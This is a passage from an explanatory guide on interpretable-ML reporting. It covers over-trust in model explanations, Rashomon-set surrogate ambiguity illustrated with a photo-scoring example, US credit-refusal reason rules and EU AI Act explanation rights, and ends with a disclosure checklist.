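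Visible mistakes can have the opposite effect. An exploratory analysis in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026), based on bird pictures, suggests that wrongly detected concepts can lead people to reject correct predictions. Letting people correct the concepts may reduce this. Such a rejection would be especially unjustified with an outside model, because the tagger that mistook an awning for a pool did not affect the score.

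Input-based explanations create misplaced confidence, as concept-based ones do. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) reports on 3,735 instances of analysts working with AI and explanations based on Shapley values. The explanations made the analysts more confident but didn't improve their performance.

What the explanation includes matters as well. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) defines *false trust* as

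false trust = wrong answers judged correct / all answers judged correct.

False trust is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If readers accept 50 answers and 10 are wrong, false trust is 20 per cent. In one study, participants judged answers from a language model and earned a bonus for being right. False trust was very high when they saw an explanation in favour of the answer, and lowest when they saw both its merits and its weaknesses.

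Readers are particularly bad at noticing omissions. Participants in *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) read explanations with different kinds of error. When the model's verdict was correct, they missed an omission and still reported high trust or agreement in 42 per cent of cases, compared with 11 per cent for contradictions and 9 per cent for invented content. When the verdict was wrong, the figures were 35, 14 and 12 per cent. The rental company's missing column for "large blue area" is an omission. Owners won't notice it, so the company has to name the features it didn't measure.

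### Several explanations for the same scores

As the tags for "pool" and "blue water" showed, surrogates with very different weights can fit the scores equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman called this kind of multiplicity the *Rashomon effect*. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) quotes his definition of it as many different descriptions with about the same minimum error. Researchers usually apply the idea to models trained on the same data. *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025), for example, defines a *Rashomon set* as the models whose average loss on validation data is within a chosen distance of a reference model's. Applied to surrogates, with the best one as the reference, the set contains every g for which

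loss(g) ≤ loss(best g) + ε.

Suppose the table has tags for "pool" and "sun loungers", each present in 300 of the 1,000 photographs. They disagree on only 40 photographs, 20 in each direction, and the best linear surrogate gives each a weight of 0.15. If the company adds d to one weight and takes d from the other, R² falls by

d² × (share of photographs on which the tags disagree) / (variance of the scores).

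With d = 0.12 and a variance of 0.0589, the fall is 0.0144 × 0.04/0.0589, or about 0.01. A surrogate with 0.27 for pools and 0.03 for loungers is therefore almost as good as the best one, and so is one with those values swapped. A new sample of photographs could easily change which of the two fits better.

The sum of the weights is much more certain, since adding 0.12 to both would lower R² by about 0.20. The company can safely report that photographs with both features score about 0.30 higher than photographs with neither, and that it can't tell from the data how much of the 0.30 is due to each feature. If an owner asks about pools alone, the company can give the range from 0.03 to 0.27 and test the effect of a pool by editing some photographs.

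Interactions between features, like correlated features, can make surrogates disagree. According to *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025), some models rely on interactions where others do equally well with separate effects. One surrogate might therefore have a rule for "pool in summer", while another adds a weight for "pool" to one for "summer". The way a feature is recorded can also affect the explanation, a problem that Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) studied for SHAP in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*. The company could record pools as a yes-or-no tag, a size or several types, and should check whether its conclusion holds for each.

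An explanation fitted before the company retrains its model may also be wrong afterwards, even if the new model is just as accurate. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) notes that the same prediction may have different explanations under two equally accurate scoring models.

### Uncertainty from the labels and the fit

Most statistical software calculates an interval for a weight as if every tag were correct. For the tagger with random mistakes and all 1,000 photographs, that interval would run from about 0.21 to 0.27. It excludes 0.30, the weight with correct tags, and more photographs would narrow it around the wrong number.

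The interval of 0.25 to 0.37 for the corrected weight is about twice as wide because it allows for errors in the labels as well as chance in the fit. It doesn't cover uncertainty from the choice of tagger or from how the fit divides weight between two correlated tags. Those need separate lines in the report, such as the weight with a second tagger and the range of weights across surrogates that fit almost equally well.

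Readers seem to respond to such numbers. In *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025), 196 people rated the second of two systems as more trustworthy after seeing percentage estimates, which was consistent with those estimates. This baseline check didn't compare percentages with wording such as "fairly sure", so it doesn't establish that percentages are the best format. The company can give both numbers and words, for example "about 0.31, and probably between 0.25 and 0.37".

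### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Some organisations must give reasons by law. In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant its principal reasons, or at least notice of the right to receive them. *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary from the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors "actually considered or scored". If the lender uses a scoring system, the reasons must relate only to factors scored in that system, and the lender must include every principal one. If "age of automobile" was a principal reason, the lender must list it, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with credit.

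The lender can find the reasons in several ways. One is to compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for all applicants and report the largest shortfalls. In a scorecard that adds up points, these shortfalls are the same as interventional Shapley values, which assign zero to anything the model doesn't receive.

An explanation has to name the real factor precisely. In an example from the Federal Reserve's parallel regulation (unofficial copy on CustomsMobile), a lender that considers only references from banks has to write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references".

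This wording still stood in late 2026, although the rules around it had changed. On 12 May 2025 the CFPB withdrew two circulars, one on credit decisions by complex algorithms and one on the use of sample forms, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* list, but the commentary's requirement stayed in place. In April 2026 the agency also amended Regulation B to state that the Act doesn't recognise liability for disparate impact, as the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* explains. The change took effect on 21 July 2026, according to GAO's report to Congress, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026). The amendment weakens one legal motive for auditing a credit model with race as a non-input feature, but doesn't alter the duty to give accurate reasons.

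An outside fact can't be a reason for a refusal under these rules if the model never received it. A computed description is a harder case. Suppose a lender's model reads applicants' letters, and an outside model labels some of the letters "irregular income". The label may predict refusals very well without being a factor that the lender's model considered. If edits to the letters show that the lender's model responds to irregular income, the lender has a better argument that the label describes a real factor. The commentary doesn't address this situation, and a lender would be safer with a model whose scored factors it can name.

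### The right to an explanation in the European Union

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, on a European Commission website, sets out a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the organisation using an AI system, covering the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The right applies to decisions based on most of the high-risk systems in Annex III of the AI Act, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. National Law Review lists credit assessment among the Annex III uses, which almost certainly don't include scoring holiday photographs.

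As of late 2026, the amended AI Act doesn't make clear whether anyone can use the right in Article 86 before 2 December 2027. The Act began to apply generally in August 2026, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), and no amendment has postponed Article 86 itself. But the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk, and the main duties for those systems, until 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by that date are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities have a separate deadline in 2030.

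Article 86 has no equivalent of "actually considered or scored", so it leaves more room for non-input features. A bank could use such a feature to make an explanation clearer, for example by grouping many transactions under "irregular income". But if the model doesn't respond to irregular income, presenting it as a main element of the decision would mislead the applicant, even if the wording is clear. The bank should say that the label came from another model and describe the evidence connecting it to the decision.

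### What a report should disclose

1. *The claim.* Say whether each finding is an association, a use or an effect, and give it in one sentence.
2. *The explained model.* Give its version, the output explained and the cases covered, such as 1,000 photographs of seaside villas.
3. *The features.* Define each one and say whether it is a regrouped input, a computed description or an outside fact. Show about 16 and no more than 32.
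4. *The outside model.* Give its version, prompt, thresholds and date, and any part or training data that it is known to share with the explained model.
5. *Label errors.* Give the number of hand-labelled cases, the sensitivity and specificity for each feature, and whether the errors go with the score.
6. *Fidelity.* Report it on held-out cases, beside the result for shuffled tags or for always giving the most common label.
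7. *The weights.* Give the machine-tag, hand-label and corrected versions, with intervals that allow for errors in both the labels and the fit.
8. *Other explanations.* List correlated features, the range of weights among surrogates that fit almost as well, and the results with other taggers.
9. *Tests of use and effect.* Describe every edit, including those that left the score unchanged and the control edits. If nobody ran such tests, say so beside the main finding.
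10. *Omissions.* Name the features that nobody measured, those that the analysis dropped, and the kinds of case that the explanation doesn't fit.
11. *Changes.* Say who will repeat the analysis when either model changes, and how a reader can report a wrong label.
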